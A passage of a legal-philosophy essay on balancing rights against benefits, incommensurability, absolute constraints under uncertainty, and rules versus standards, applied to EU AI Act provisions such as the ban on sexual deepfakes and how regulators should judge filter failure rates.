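Raz also gave the best-known argument that some options have no ranking. Suppose a woman could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither seems better. Perhaps the two careers are equally good. If so, the smallest improvement to one should settle the matter, just as a grain of sand tips a balanced pair of scales. But if the law firm offers another €500 a year, she will probably find the choice as hard as before. In general terms, the argument runs:

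1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A and B are not equally good, because anything better than A would then be better than B.

The argument also applies to the city looking for benefit fraud. Choosing households at random intrudes less on families, while choosing them with a model recovers more money. If the council thinks neither method is better, recovering another €500 through random checks would hardly decide the question. This is awkward for Alexy's weight formula, which represents a stalemate as two equal numbers. If the two sides were equal, a court could toss a coin, and few people would accept that in a case about their rights.

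One reply is that the woman doesn't know which career is better. Another is that "better" is a vague word, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. On this view it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better.

Chang accepts that the careers aren't equal but denies that they are incomparable. She thinks there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Two options are on a par if they differ in value but the difference favours neither. She supports this with her "chaining argument", which compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor. A series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. Chang holds that one small improvement can't make a sculptor incomparable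 with Mozart if the two were comparable before. If so, Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to destroy it, but someone who keeps taking grains ends up with no heap. If "comparable with" is vague too, a long series of steps that each seem to preserve comparability does not prove that it survives to the end. Chang denies that the phrase is vague, but Elson finds her defence unsuccessful. His objection is serious because the argument depends entirely on the claim that a small step can't remove comparability.

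Judges and legislatures can leave part of this dispute to philosophers, because the values at stake don't determine an answer whether the options are on a par, incomparable or vaguely ranked. Somebody still has to choose. The choice is easier to defend as rational if the options are on a par. Chang also thinks that someone who chooses between such options can commit to one, and so create a reason to stay with it.

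Such a commitment is useful because a series of reasonable changes can leave everyone worse off. Suppose random checks recover €2 million a year, the model recovers €5 million but intrudes more, and the two are on a par. The council adopts the model. A few years later, a new council returns to random checks, which now recover only €1.9 million because experienced inspectors have left. Each change was defensible, since losing €100,000 a year is not enough to make random checks worse than the model overall. But the city has ended up with a worse version of its original system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same problem for someone who keeps changing careers. A legislature could prevent it by deciding once and keeping to the decision. This is a good reason for a fixed rule, but a rule permitting the model would work as well as a ban.

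### The objection to proportionality

In 1988, the US Supreme Court had to balance a state's interests against a burden on trade between states. Justice Antonin Scalia thought this was like judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Machín Mezher (2026), in *La racionalidad de la ponderación ante la objeción de «inconmensurabilidad»*, finds that this objection, that the things being balanced have no common measure, has recently gained importance in the courts. In 2023, three justices relied on it in a case about California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens. Pork producers argued that the costs to farmers in other states outweighed the ban's benefits. The justices thought a court couldn't compare those costs with the moral benefits and should leave the choice to voters and their representatives.

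Lord Leggatt endorsed the same objection in a 2025 dissent in the UK Supreme Court. He would have ruled for the businessman Eugene Shvidler, whose assets the government had frozen as part of its sanctions against Russia. The objection doesn't consistently favour either the individual or the state, since the American justices would not use balancing to strike down a law and Leggatt would not use it to rule for the government.

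Stavros Tsakyrakis called incommensurability the most effective criticism of balancing, and Francisco Urbina called it the most underrated. Tsakyrakis also complained that balancing leaves out moral reasoning because it aims to look neutral. Urbina argues that privacy and security are different kinds of goods, with no common property by which both can be measured. If one house is bigger and another is prettier, adding rooms to the bigger one doesn't make it pretty. Likewise, more security doesn't make up for less privacy.

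Timothy Endicott traces the difficulty to vagueness. He discusses a British rule that refused marriage visas to couples unless both partners were at least 21. The government wanted to protect young women from forced marriage, but the rule also separated couples who had married freely. The rule would clearly have been disproportionate if it had prevented hardly any forced marriages, and clearly proportionate if it had prevented a great many and separated almost nobody. Endicott thinks that between these extremes the comparison can have no true answer, even for a judge who knows all the facts. He still accepts that a legal system may have good reasons to let judges decide.

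Virgílio Afonso da Silva, a defender of proportionality, replies that the critics confuse having no common unit of measurement with having no way to rank interests. In his view, judges need only rank the interference with a right and the importance of the benefit as light, moderate or serious, without knowing by how much one outweighs the other. Alexy adds that judges compare the two from a common point of view, their importance under the constitution. On this account, the tobacco warnings are an easy case even though freedom and health are very different.

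This answers Scalia's objection but not quite Urbina's. Interferences with privacy can be ranked, and so can benefits to the public, but balancing needs a single ranking that places a serious loss of privacy above a moderate saving of money. "Constitutional importance" might provide that ranking, or it might just be a name for whatever the judge decides. Urbina says that intuitions about easy cases don't show how anyone makes the comparison. Even so, the tobacco case is hard to explain if the two rankings are unrelated. People seem able to compare a right with a benefit when one is much more important than the other, but struggle when the difference is small.

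Möller answered Urbina in *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication* (2014). He takes talk of balancing privacy and security to mean only that the two conflict, and that judges need a moral argument about how much of each to protect. They don't have to measure anything. This is a good defence of balancing as an activity, but it gives up much of what made balancing attractive as a method. A company that balances this way in its own risk file has much less supervision than a judge, who publishes her reasons and can be overruled by a higher court.

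Machín Mezher concludes that the objection does not show that balancing is irrational. In his view, many supposedly incommensurable cases are comparable, or are exact or rough ties. But he warns that vague criteria can cause problems for the rule of law.

### Three ways to number the same ranking

Da Silva's reply works best when one interference is weighed against one benefit and both are certain. If "serious" ranks above "moderate", any numbers that respect the order give the same result. Most decisions are more complicated. Suppose the city's model seriously interferes with families' right to private life but has two moderate benefits, recovering money and letting the city pay honest claimants faster. A ranking can't show whether two moderate benefits outweigh one serious harm, so someone has to assign numbers to the three grades.

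| Light, moderate, serious | One serious interference | Two moderate benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | The benefits win |
| 1, 2, 4 (Alexy) | 4 | 4 | Stalemate |
| 1, 3, 9 | 9 | 6 | The right wins |

All three scales put the grades in the same order, and the facts about the model and the families are the same under each. The right prevails only if a serious interference counts for more than twice as much as a moderate benefit, and the words "serious" and "moderate" don't specify that ratio.

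Doubtful evidence causes the same problem even with a single benefit. If the evidence for the serious interference is merely plausible, Alexy's formula halves its weight. Against one moderate benefit that is certain, the right then loses 1.5 to 2 on the first scale, ties 2 to 2 on Alexy's and wins 4.5 to 3 on the last. So the formula depends on the numbers assigned to the grades, not just their order, despite what its defenders say about ordinal comparison.

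Alexy's reason for doubling the numbers at each step counts against an evenly spaced scale such as 1, 2, 3, but it doesn't favour doubling over tripling. Whoever picks the numbers is deciding how many people's moderate gains can justify a serious harm to someone else, which is the moral question the calculation was supposed to answer.

A steeper scale protects rights better, but never completely. If a moderate benefit counts as 3 and a serious interference as 9, four moderate benefits outweigh one serious interference, by 12 to 9. On a scale of 1, 10 and 100, it would take eleven. A legislature that wants a right to prevail over any number of lesser benefits has to stop adding those benefits together.

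*Parity, interval value, and choice*, another of Chang's papers, argues that giving each option a range instead of an exact number can't represent parity either. The careers show the difficulty, if one option counts as better only when its whole range is higher. If the legal career has a range of 4 to 6, the improved legal career needs an entirely higher range, say 7 to 9, because it is better. The musical career is neither better nor worse than either of them, so its range must overlap with both, say 5 to 8. The range for a slightly improved musical career would then have to start above 8, which would make that career better than the original legal one. But if a €500 bonus doesn't make the legal career better than the musical one, a similar bonus shouldn't make the musical career better than the legal one.

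A more modest approach is to accept only results that hold on every scale that ranks the harms and benefits in the same order. One certain serious harm then outweighs one certain moderate benefit, and two serious harms outweigh a serious and a moderate benefit. This doesn't settle the city's case, so the council has to defend its choice without claiming that it follows from arithmetic.

### Severity scales for fundamental rights

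Because the Act requires providers to estimate the severity of harms to rights, researchers have tried to show how. Gianclaudio Malgieri and Cristiana Santos have studied how to assess the severity of effects on fundamental rights. Claudio Novelli and co-authors adapted a model from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025), which Novelli co-wrote, builds on that model.

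In the model, severity depends on the source of the harm, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable the people are. Likelihood depends on what could cause the harm and the measures against it. For software that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, the causes include poor training data and the software's opacity. Poverty, lack of education or belonging to an ethnic minority can make a defendant more vulnerable.

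Ferrigno and colleagues separate the size of a risk from its acceptability. The assessor first estimates likelihood and severity, then applies a further test that weighs the harm against the system's benefits, which Ferrigno and colleagues call a qualitative judgment. This shows where the value choice is made. But it lets an assessor approve a harmful system if its benefits are large enough, and Article 9 doesn't clearly provide for such a test.

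They think fundamental rights are hard to rank in the abstract, and prefer priorities that hold only in particular situations. One of their examples is a university that allocates scholarships with AI. It could ask students for consent and store little data, which promotes privacy, non-discrimination and dignity. Or it could do without consent and select by income, which promotes social assistance, or by academic record, which promotes merit. Both of these options weaken privacy.

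If we counted the rights that each design promotes and subtracted those it harms, the consent-based design would win by three to nil. But Ferrigno and colleagues also describe privacy as a bundle of five rights, one of which is dignity. Counting those five separately would give this design a much higher score and count dignity twice. Ferrigno and colleagues don't propose such a tally, but a provider who used one could change the result by dividing rights up differently, without altering any of its estimates of severity. This would be another form of risk hacking, and hard to spot because every entry could be accurate.

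Orwat and colleagues treat quantifying and adding up risks as a value choice, like setting acceptable risk levels. They also note that laws such as the GDPR are often written for judges, who interpret them after the event and in a particular context. A provider has to turn the same concepts into measurements before anything has happened. A severity scale can still help if it covers one right at a time. For example, a provider can use it to rank rejecting applicants because of a disability as a more serious form of unequal treatment than misreading a date in a way that moves someone down a few places. Once the provider adds up harms to different rights, it has to decide how much a harm to one right counts against a harm to another, and an authority should ask who made that decision and why.

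### Does incommensurability justify a ban?

A legislature that bans an AI system is ranking its benefits against its harm to rights, even if no single score can show which is greater. When the EU forbids employers to use software to read applicants' emotions, it makes an unusually confident comparison, because it puts the applicants' protection above every gain in the quality of hiring. If the two were incomparable, the legislature could not say that protection matters more, and it would have no better reason to ban the software than to allow it.

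Chang makes a similar point about friendship. If friendship and money can't be compared, neither can rank above the other. Yet people who would never sell a friend for money would give up money to keep one, so they evidently rank friendship above money. Defenders of the emotion ban are in the same position, since they would refuse to give up applicants' protection for better hiring but would accept somewhat worse hiring to protect applicants.

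The exceptions in Article 5 also depend on comparisons. By exempting safety uses from the ban on emotion recognition, the legislators implied that a worker's interest in keeping her feelings private matters more than efficient recruitment but may have to give way to preventing accidents. They couldn't have drawn that line if the interest couldn't be compared with anything else.

A better defense of the ban is that certain trades are wrong. Many countries forbid people to sell their votes, and they don't first work out what a vote is worth. A legislature could likewise decide that employers should not be able to buy access to what applicants feel. This argument is about power and respect, and it doesn't depend on whether rights and benefits can be measured in a common unit.

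## When a violation is only probable

A ban on selling votes is easy to follow because a voter knows when someone is offering her money. The provider of an image generator, however, can't tell in advance whether the next request will produce a sexual deepfake, and an order never to make one doesn't specify how much risk of making one is allowed.

A risk-weighted rule can handle a violation that is only probable by counting a harm half as much when it is half as likely. This doesn't work for a side-constraint, which holds however much good a breach would do and so gives the breach no weight to multiply by its probability.

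Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue against absolute constraints using a case in which someone can't be sure whether an act would violate one. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a bystander can save them only by shooting him. Suppose morality permits her to kill him if he is attacking the ten on purpose, but absolutely forbids it if he doesn't know he is endangering them. She can't tell which is true, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he doesn't know. An absolutist has to say whether that chance is enough to forbid shooting.

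### Three answers

In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) considers and rejects three answers that a believer in absolute constraints could give.

A deontologist could refuse to take any chance of violating a constraint. That would forbid the bystander to shoot, but it would also forbid courts to convict anyone, because evidence never completely rules out innocence. Ordinary life would be impossible too, since driving a friend to the airport might kill a pedestrian and almost any action might break a forgotten promise.

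A deontologist could instead apply the constraint only when a breach is certain. Since almost nothing is certain, it would then almost never apply. A judge could imprison a man who was 99 per cent likely to be innocent, if the public benefit were large enough.

Or she could set a threshold. If it is 6 per cent, the bystander may shoot, because the risk is only 5 per cent. This is closer to how people behave, but the figure looks arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks what principle could favour a limit of 0.1 per cent over 0.2 or 0.01. The objection has less force against a law than against a moral theory, because legislatures often set somewhat arbitrary numbers, such as speed limits. Thresholds have a worse problem, which a legislature can't solve by picking a number.

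### Two shots and one bullet

A second skier is coming down another path towards ten other people. The chance that he is oblivious is also 5 per cent, and independent of the first. The bystander may shoot either man. But if she shoots both, the probability that at least one of them is oblivious is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)² = 0.0975

That is 9.75 per cent, which is over the threshold. So she may shoot either skier, whatever she does about the other, but she may not shoot both. Philosophers call this the agglomeration problem.

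She could try to avoid it by judging each shot separately. Smith and Jackson then suppose that she can hit both men with one bullet. This single act has a 9.75 per cent chance of a breach, so the threshold forbids it. The threshold would allow her to use two bullets, but it is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters.

An agent could also add up the risk of everything she does. Huemer tests this on a court system that punishes people only when the probability of their innocence is below a thousandth of the threshold, or 0.006 per cent if the threshold is 6 per cent. Even with such extraordinary caution, a million convictions would put about 60 innocent people in prison, and the courts would have passed the 6 per cent limit long before then. If each juror had a personal allowance instead, the proof needed against a defendant would depend on who sat on the jury. One jury might convict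 at 95 per cent certainty, while another that had already convicted someone with a 4 per cent chance of innocence might need 99 per cent.

### One person at a time

A constraint may exist to protect individuals, in which case risks should not be added across people. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (Aboodi, Borer and Enoch 2008) defends thresholds by basing constraints on what each person is entitled to object to. Each skier can object to his own 5 per cent chance of being wrongly shot, but not to the other man's. Nobody's risk is above 6 per cent, so the bystander may shoot both, with one bullet or two. The same reasoning applies to courts, which are almost certain to punish some innocent people every year but pose only a small risk to any particular innocent person.

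Huemer points out that the agglomeration problem returns when two acts endanger the same person. He also describes a soldier in a just war, with a threshold of 10 per cent. The soldier can frighten the enemy's leader into surrender by shooting the leader's brother, who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent civilian. Or he can have a computer choose at random one of ten cities, each with a million innocent inhabitants, and destroy it with a nuclear missile. Either act would end the war and save many more lives than it took. Shooting the brother exceeds the threshold. The missile doesn't, because each inhabitant's risk is exactly 10 per cent, so under this threshold the soldier has to use the missile.

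This example is very damaging, and it matters for software because software often spreads a small risk over millions of people whom nobody has singled out.

### A threshold nobody has to choose

In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney tries to derive the threshold from a principle of rational choice called stochastic dominance. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. If one ticket pays $1 when a coin lands heads and another pays $2 when it lands tails, the tails ticket dominates, even though the heads ticket pays more when the coin lands heads.

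In Tarsney's main example, someone has tickets to a big game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Going to the game would be more fun, but breaking a promise is worse than any dull afternoon, and keeping one is better than any game. If the chance that he promised is 50 per cent, the options compare like this:

| Result at least as good as | If he paints | If he goes to the game |
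|---|---|---|
| Painting, with no promise to keep | 100% | 50% |
| The game, with no promise broken | 50% | 50% |
| Keeping a promise | 50% | 0% |

Painting is at least as likely as going to the game to reach each level, and more likely to reach some, so he should paint. If the chance of a promise falls to 49 per cent, going to the game has a 51 per cent chance of reaching the middle level and painting has only 49, so painting no longer dominates. In simple cases the threshold is therefore 50 per cent, and it follows from the ranking of the outcomes without a measure of how bad a broken promise is.

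Tarsney's threshold is the same for breaking a promise as for punishing the innocent. It would allow a judge to imprison someone with a 49 per cent chance of being innocent. Tarsney replies that dominance sets only a minimum and that other principles may demand more caution. But he would then have to use those principles to explain where the stricter threshold comes from, which is the question he set out to answer.

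On agglomeration, Tarsney argues that constraints apply to single choices, and that hitting two skiers with one bullet is two choices carried out by one movement. This argument fails if the bystander can only shoot both or neither, and he admits that the result is very counterintuitive. He also asks whether someone may take a thousand separate risks of 1 per cent of killing an innocent person, each to save ten others. The chance of killing at least one is about 99.996 per cent. If she may take the risks one at a time, it seems odd to forbid her to press one button that takes them all. But if she may press the button, it is hard to see why she should have to stop on learning that exactly ten innocent people will die, or what their names are, and if she need not stop, nothing is left of the absolute constraint. Tarsney thinks the least bad option is to allow the separate risks but forbid the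 button.

### Capping the benefits

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach 2017) defends the view that some considerations come before any amount of others. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description of this approach, the agent first minimises expected breaches of a constraint and considers benefits only to break ties, but ignores breaches that are improbable enough. If the agent counted those breaches too, the smallest difference in risk would outweigh every benefit. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) calls ignoring improbable outcomes "discounting" and says that it solves many stubborn problems. But discounting doesn't settle which probability to assess, and the chance of a breach may be negligible for one request but not for a day's requests.

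Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, later proved that an absolutist rule that depends only on an act's own risk, without comparing it with the alternatives, will sometimes treat equivalent acts differently. Such a rule can also fail to rank the less wrongful of two acts higher when both do equal good.

One kind of theory that can handle probable violations caps the value of benefits. In the encyclopedia's example, saving any number of lives is worth at most 100 points, and killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000. Saving lives can then never justify killing someone for certain, but saving enough of them can justify a risk of up to 10 per cent. Lee-Stronach defends the cap by arguing that the value of doing good depends on not doing certain wrongs, so making a society happy by torturing a child has little or no moral value. That is a good reason to have a cap, but it doesn't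 determine how high the cap should be. With a cap of 10 points, the largest acceptable risk would be 1 per cent.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is itself a violation. He considered a probability threshold that is lower for worse harms. On one version, an act violates a person's rights if the probability of the harm multiplied by its size exceeds a fixed limit. He saw that this fits badly with the idea that stealing even a pin violates the owner's rights. The harm is so small that a limit high enough to allow everyday risks would also allow the theft.

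He therefore considered letting people put others at risk if they paid compensation. He objected that this would leave fear uncompensated. If the law allowed assault at a price, victims would be paid, but people who spent years afraid of an assault that never came would get nothing. The same is true of deepfakes. A company could pay every woman who found a fake of herself, but not every woman who had stopped posting photographs for fear of one.

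Nozick also thought that people who are disadvantaged by a ban on a risky activity may deserve compensation. His example is an epileptic who is forbidden to drive, though he might never have hurt anyone, but he thought someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with a stranger's head deserves nothing. This principle concerns who should bear the burden of caution and doesn't settle how much risk is too much.

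### A hundred million requests a day

If an image generator answers 100 million requests a day, and each has a one in ten million chance of producing a sexual deepfake of a real person, it will produce ten a day on average. If the failures are independent, the chance of a day with none is about one in 22,000, so the company could expect one such day every 60 years.

To bring the chance of a breach on any given day below 6 per cent, the company would have to cut the failure rate to about one in 1.6 billion. For a whole year, it would need about one in 590 billion. The verdict therefore depends on the period, and even more on what the threshold is applied to. The table shows several possibilities, using some further invented numbers.

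| What the law judges | Probability of a breach | Within the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 0.00001% | Yes |
| An ordinary person over a year, if 200 million people share the risk equally | 0.0018% | Yes |
| A celebrity who features in 2 million requests a year | 18% | No |
| The system over a day | 99.995% | No |
| One of 200 copies of the system that share the day's requests | 4.9% | Yes |
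| The firm that runs all 200 copies | 99.995% | No |

Judging each output separately makes almost any generator lawful, because the provider never has to add up its failures. Judging by the affected person, as Aboodi and his co-authors would, protects the celebrity. But the company could comply by blocking every request that mentions her, which would not protect the ten people a day who aren't famous.

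Judging the whole system counts those people, but a company can escape by splitting the system into copies. A law can prevent that by judging the firm instead. It would then treat a start-up with the same filters and 500,000 requests a day more leniently than a larger company, even though the start-up's engineers were no more careful. That is partly fair, since the start-up makes about one deepfake every 20 days. But a threshold makes the start-up's business legal and the larger company's illegal, although they differ only in degree.

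The probability of at least one breach is also a poor measure if failures come in clusters. Perhaps the filters work perfectly on 99 days out of 100, and on the other day somebody publishes a trick that yields 1,000 deepfakes. The average is still ten a day, but the chance of a breach on any given day is only 1 per cent, so the system passes.

The philosophers' proposals don't remove the difficulty. On Tarsney's view, a provider that makes a single choice to release the generator is almost certain to breach the constraint. If it chose each answer separately, each choice would be almost certain not to breach it. Releasing a system looks much more like one choice, since nobody at the company decides on each picture. Capping the benefits is stricter still. If each deepfake counts as a loss of 1,000 points and all the good the generator does counts for at most 100, the benefits can outweigh only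 a tenth of an expected deepfake. The generator would reach that limit after a million requests, or about 14 minutes, and the company would have to shut it down.

### "Reasonably likely" and "reliably prevent"

The AI Act uses more than one unit. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, summarises the new ban on sexual deepfakes as a bar on systems without adequate technical safeguards, so for the provider of a general generator the unit is the system. A user who sets out to make a deepfake can break the law with a single picture, and a company's maximum fine depends on the whole firm's turnover.

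The ban's safeguard clause requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material. The phrase seems to allow some failures, since people would call a brake reliable even if it failed once in ten million uses. But a failure rate per request doesn't show how often the filters stop attempts to make a deepfake. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests in a day and ten of them succeed in producing a deepfake. If a million of the requests were attempts, one attempt in 100,000 got through. If only 20 were attempts, the filters missed half of them. The provider could truthfully report one failure in ten million requests in both cases. An authority should therefore ask for the failure rate per attempt, which is also easier to test. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one attempt in 100,000 succeeds takes about 300,000 attempts without a failure, whereas showing a rate below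 one in ten million ordinary requests takes about 30 million requests without one.

The bans on manipulation and exploitation apply when significant harm has happened or is "reasonably likely" to happen. As with the CV ranker's risk score, whether harm is reasonably likely can depend on whether one person or everyone is counted. If a chatbot uses deceptive techniques to sell bets and leads one user in 100,000 to gamble away their savings, the harm is very unlikely for any one user but almost certain to happen to someone among ten million users.

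The Act doesn't say how probable harm must be, or whether to assess the probability that a system harms a given user or that it harms anyone at all. Assessing the system as a whole fits the text better, because one of the prohibited acts is placing a system on the market, which a provider does once and not once per user. Almost any popular product is likely to harm somebody, but the ban's other conditions limit its reach, since an authority must also show a manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs people's decisions. Once a user has lost their savings because of a chatbot, for example, the authority can rely on that harm without estimating its probability. "Reasonably likely" therefore matters most before anyone has been hurt, when there is the least evidence.

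### Forbidding the risky act itself

In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum (2017) argues that constraints apply mainly to what people do intentionally, and that risk changes what kind of act a person performs. He rejects the assumption that a risky act is a forbidden act multiplied by a probability. In one of his examples, a driver could save time by crossing farmland where children often play, but his truck is too high for him to see them. He may not cross, even if he is carrying food for famine relief, but he may cross during the harvest, when strict rules keep the children away. Tenenbaum considers these different acts, rather than the same act with different chances of killing a child.

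For AI, this suggests banning things a provider knows it is doing. A provider knows whether it advertises an app for undressing people, and whether it released a generator without testing the filters. The AI Act's ban on systems intended for sexual deepfakes works this way and needs no estimate of probability. A ban on skipping tests wouldn't need one either, but a provider could obey it by running a few easy tests. The Act's requirement of "reasonable and adequate" safeguards is meant to prevent that, but to apply it, an authority has to consider how likely the filters are to fail.

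## Rules and standards

EU legislators could have replaced the phrase "reasonable and adequate" safeguards with a number, for example by requiring an image generator's filters to stop 99,999 of every 100,000 attempts to make a sexual deepfake. Providers would then have known what to achieve before release, but legislators would first have had to find out whether the figure was achievable and strict enough. Under the wording they chose, providers, authorities and courts have to work out later how strict safeguards can and should be. Lawmakers face the same choice between a rule and a standard when they write risk-weighted duties.

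### The cost of working out the law

Kaplow compares the costs of rules and standards. A rule usually costs more to create, because lawmakers have to research what it should require before anyone acts. A standard costs more to use, because each company has to predict how a court would judge its plans, and the court has to decide the matter if there is a dispute. The better choice therefore depends a lot on how often people use the law.

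Suppose a rule costs €10 million to write and €1,000 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs €1 million to write and €10,000 to apply. For n applications, they cost the same when:

10,000,000 + 1,000n = 1,000,000 + 10,000n

This gives n = 1,000. With 200 applications, the standard costs €3 million and the rule €10.2 million. With 5,000, the standard costs €51 million and the rule €15 million.

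A company applies a law whenever it checks whether the law allows it to sell a product, so companies can apply the same law thousands of times without a court case. This favours rules for CV-ranking tools, where many vendors and employers ask much the same questions, and standards for the largest AI models, which only a few companies train.

The calculation assumes that the cases are alike and that the right answer stays the same. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, notes that standards do better when the relevant facts vary a lot or the answer changes quickly. For instance, leaving out a safety device may go from reasonable to careless within a year as the device gets cheaper. Suppose companies apply a law 200 times a year for ten years. A rule that lasts the whole decade costs €12 million, and a standard costs €21 million. If lawmakers have to replace the rule every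 two years at full cost, the total rises to €52 million. Rules remain cheaper than the standard only if each of the four rewrites costs less than €2.25 million.

Standards can also become cheaper to apply as courts interpret them. In one of Korobkin's examples, the law requires landlords to provide "habitable" flats, and a court decides that a flat without heating is not habitable. Once later courts treat that decision as settled, part of the standard has become a rule. The first few decisions on deepfake filters could have the same effect, though the providers in those cases would pay the legal costs of a clarification that their competitors get for free.

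Kaplow also considers how the law affects behaviour. People are more likely to act on a rule, because they can find out cheaply what it requires of them. Suppose there are 400 companies, well below the break-even point, and half of them guess what a standard requires instead of paying €10,000 for advice. The standard then costs only €3 million to write and apply, against €10.4 million for the rule. But if 100 of the guesses are wrong and each does €100,000 of harm, the standard's total cost rises to €13 million. (A vague law can also make companies more careful than lawmakers intended.)

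### Over- and under-inclusion

A rule can be easy to apply and still give the wrong result. Diver illustrated this in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) with an American rule that nobody may pilot a commercial airliner after turning 60. He supposed that a pilot should retire when the expected cost of the accidents he might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training a replacement. The age limit is over-inclusive because it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. It is probably also under-inclusive, since some younger pilots are dangerous.

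Diver compared the age limit with two other ways of writing the same policy. Each has a rough counterpart in AI law.

| Who may not fly | Advantage | Drawback | Counterpart in AI law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone over 60 | Everybody understands it | It fits the purpose badly | A limit on training compute |
| Anyone who poses an "unreasonable risk" of an accident | It seems to follow the purpose closely | People interpret it differently | "Reasonable and adequate" safeguards |
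| Anyone whose age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and so on match an entry in a set of tables | It is objective and may be accurate | It is hard to use | A long harmonised standard |

Diver calls these qualities transparency (everyone gives the words the same meaning), congruence (the results fit the purpose) and accessibility (people can apply the rule without much effort). Improving one usually makes another worse. If lawmakers exempt "reasonably healthy" pilots from the age limit, the exemption is vague. An exemption for pilots who can lift 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes is clear but has little to do with flying.

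Diver also warns against judging a law by its wording alone. If everybody in aviation took "unreasonable risk" to mean "over 60", the standard would be as transparent as the age limit. Lawmakers could test a standard's transparency by giving people in the industry imaginary cases and checking how far their answers agree with each other and with what the lawmakers intended. He thought such experiments expensive and imperfect, but the AI Office could run one fairly cheaply on "reasonable and adequate" by describing 20 image generators to 50 providers and asking which are legal.

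Over-inclusion raises the question of why anyone should obey a rule in a case where it does no good. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discussed this in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), using the example of a restaurant that bans dogs because they often annoy customers. The ban keeps out a well-behaved dog and lets in a noisy child. If the waiter admitted every dog that seemed unlikely to annoy anyone, he would be following the purpose of the ban, and the ban itself would make no difference. Schauer concludes that a rule has force of its own only if people follow it in some cases where its purpose gives them no reason to. A strong enough reason can still override such a rule.

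A restaurant owner who bans dogs may accept some bad results from the rule because she doesn't trust the waiter to judge dogs, or because nervous customers want to know in advance that there won't be any. Distrust is a fairly strong reason for strict rules in AI law, because a company that presents its model as a harmless exception usually holds most of the evidence.

### When a company is big enough to shape the standard

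Kaplow's model assumes that a regulator can find out what precautions cost. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014) drop that assumption in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*. They discuss banks, but their model covers any precaution that costs a company money and benefits other people.

In one of their examples, converted here into euros, a precaution benefits others by €5 million. It costs some companies €1 million and others €10 million, and only each company knows its own cost. Ideally the low-cost companies would take the precaution and the high-cost ones would not, but the regulator has to set one requirement for everybody. A regulator that writes a rule has to rely on its estimate of how many companies have low costs. If it expects half to have low costs, requiring the precaution would produce an average net loss of €500,000 per company, so the regulator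 does not require it.

A regulator that uses a standard can see what companies do before deciding what to require. Suppose there are many small companies, and changing course later costs each of them €500,000. Low-cost companies expect that others have low costs too and that the requirement will be strict, so they take the precaution. High-cost companies expect the opposite and don't. The regulator can then see how many companies of each kind there are, and requires the precaution of everyone if more than 55 per cent have taken it. The average gain is €760,000 per company, even after some have had to change course.

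With a single large company, the regulator can't learn this way. If taking the precaution revealed that its costs were low, the company would leave it out and let the regulator believe that its costs were high. The problem is worse when precautions are expensive to add later. Suppose the precaution would cost €1 million if built in at the start, but €7 million if added afterwards, and its benefit is €5 million. A regulator that acts afterwards wouldn't require it, because the cost would exceed the benefit. The company foresees this and leaves the precaution out. With a rule announced in advance, it would have spent the €1 million.

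The standard can still be the better choice with one company if the cost of changing course is intermediate, say €2 million. The company may take the precaution at first, because the regulator's threat to demand it later is credible. The regulator can set a lax requirement, since a low-cost company won't spend €2 million to remove a precaution that costs it €1 million. Only a high-cost company drops the precaution, which is what the regulator wants.

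### A few laboratories and the "state of the art"

This model is relevant to the deepfake ban because the European Parliament and Council count preventive measures as adequate if, among other things, they match the "state-of-the-art measures". Only a few companies make the most capable image generators, so their own conduct affects what the law requires of them. Suppose an authority measures the state of the art by the industry's average performance on some test. If one company lets its score fall by ten points, the average falls by two points in an industry of five equal companies, but by only 0.02 in an industry of 500.

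A standard that refers to what others in the industry do is easy to follow. Korobkin notes that a manufacturer may find it easier to copy its competitors than to learn a complex rule. If "state of the art" means the best safeguard that anyone has shown to work, a company can't lower the requirement by doing little, and a university laboratory could raise it by publishing a better filter. Large companies could still hold the requirement down by keeping cheap and effective methods secret, so an authority should ask for their unpublished test results as well as read what they publish.

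Some safeguards are much harder to change later than others. A company that runs a generator on its own servers can add a filter within days, so an authority loses little by waiting to see what works. To remove images from the training data, the company would have to train the model again. The developer of an open-weight model can't change copies that people have already downloaded. By Kotowski and colleagues' reasoning, lawmakers should fix the requirements for training data and open releases in advance, and can leave filters to a standard.

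Their model doesn't fully fit AI. It assumes that the regulator can see which precautions a company has taken and knows how much good they do, but a regulator can only sample what a generator's safeguards prevent. It also leaves out fines, which under the AI Act can be large enough to make a company reconsider doing nothing. The companies in the model don't compete by influencing the law, whereas in reality a laboratory with low costs may welcome a strict standard that burdens its rivals.

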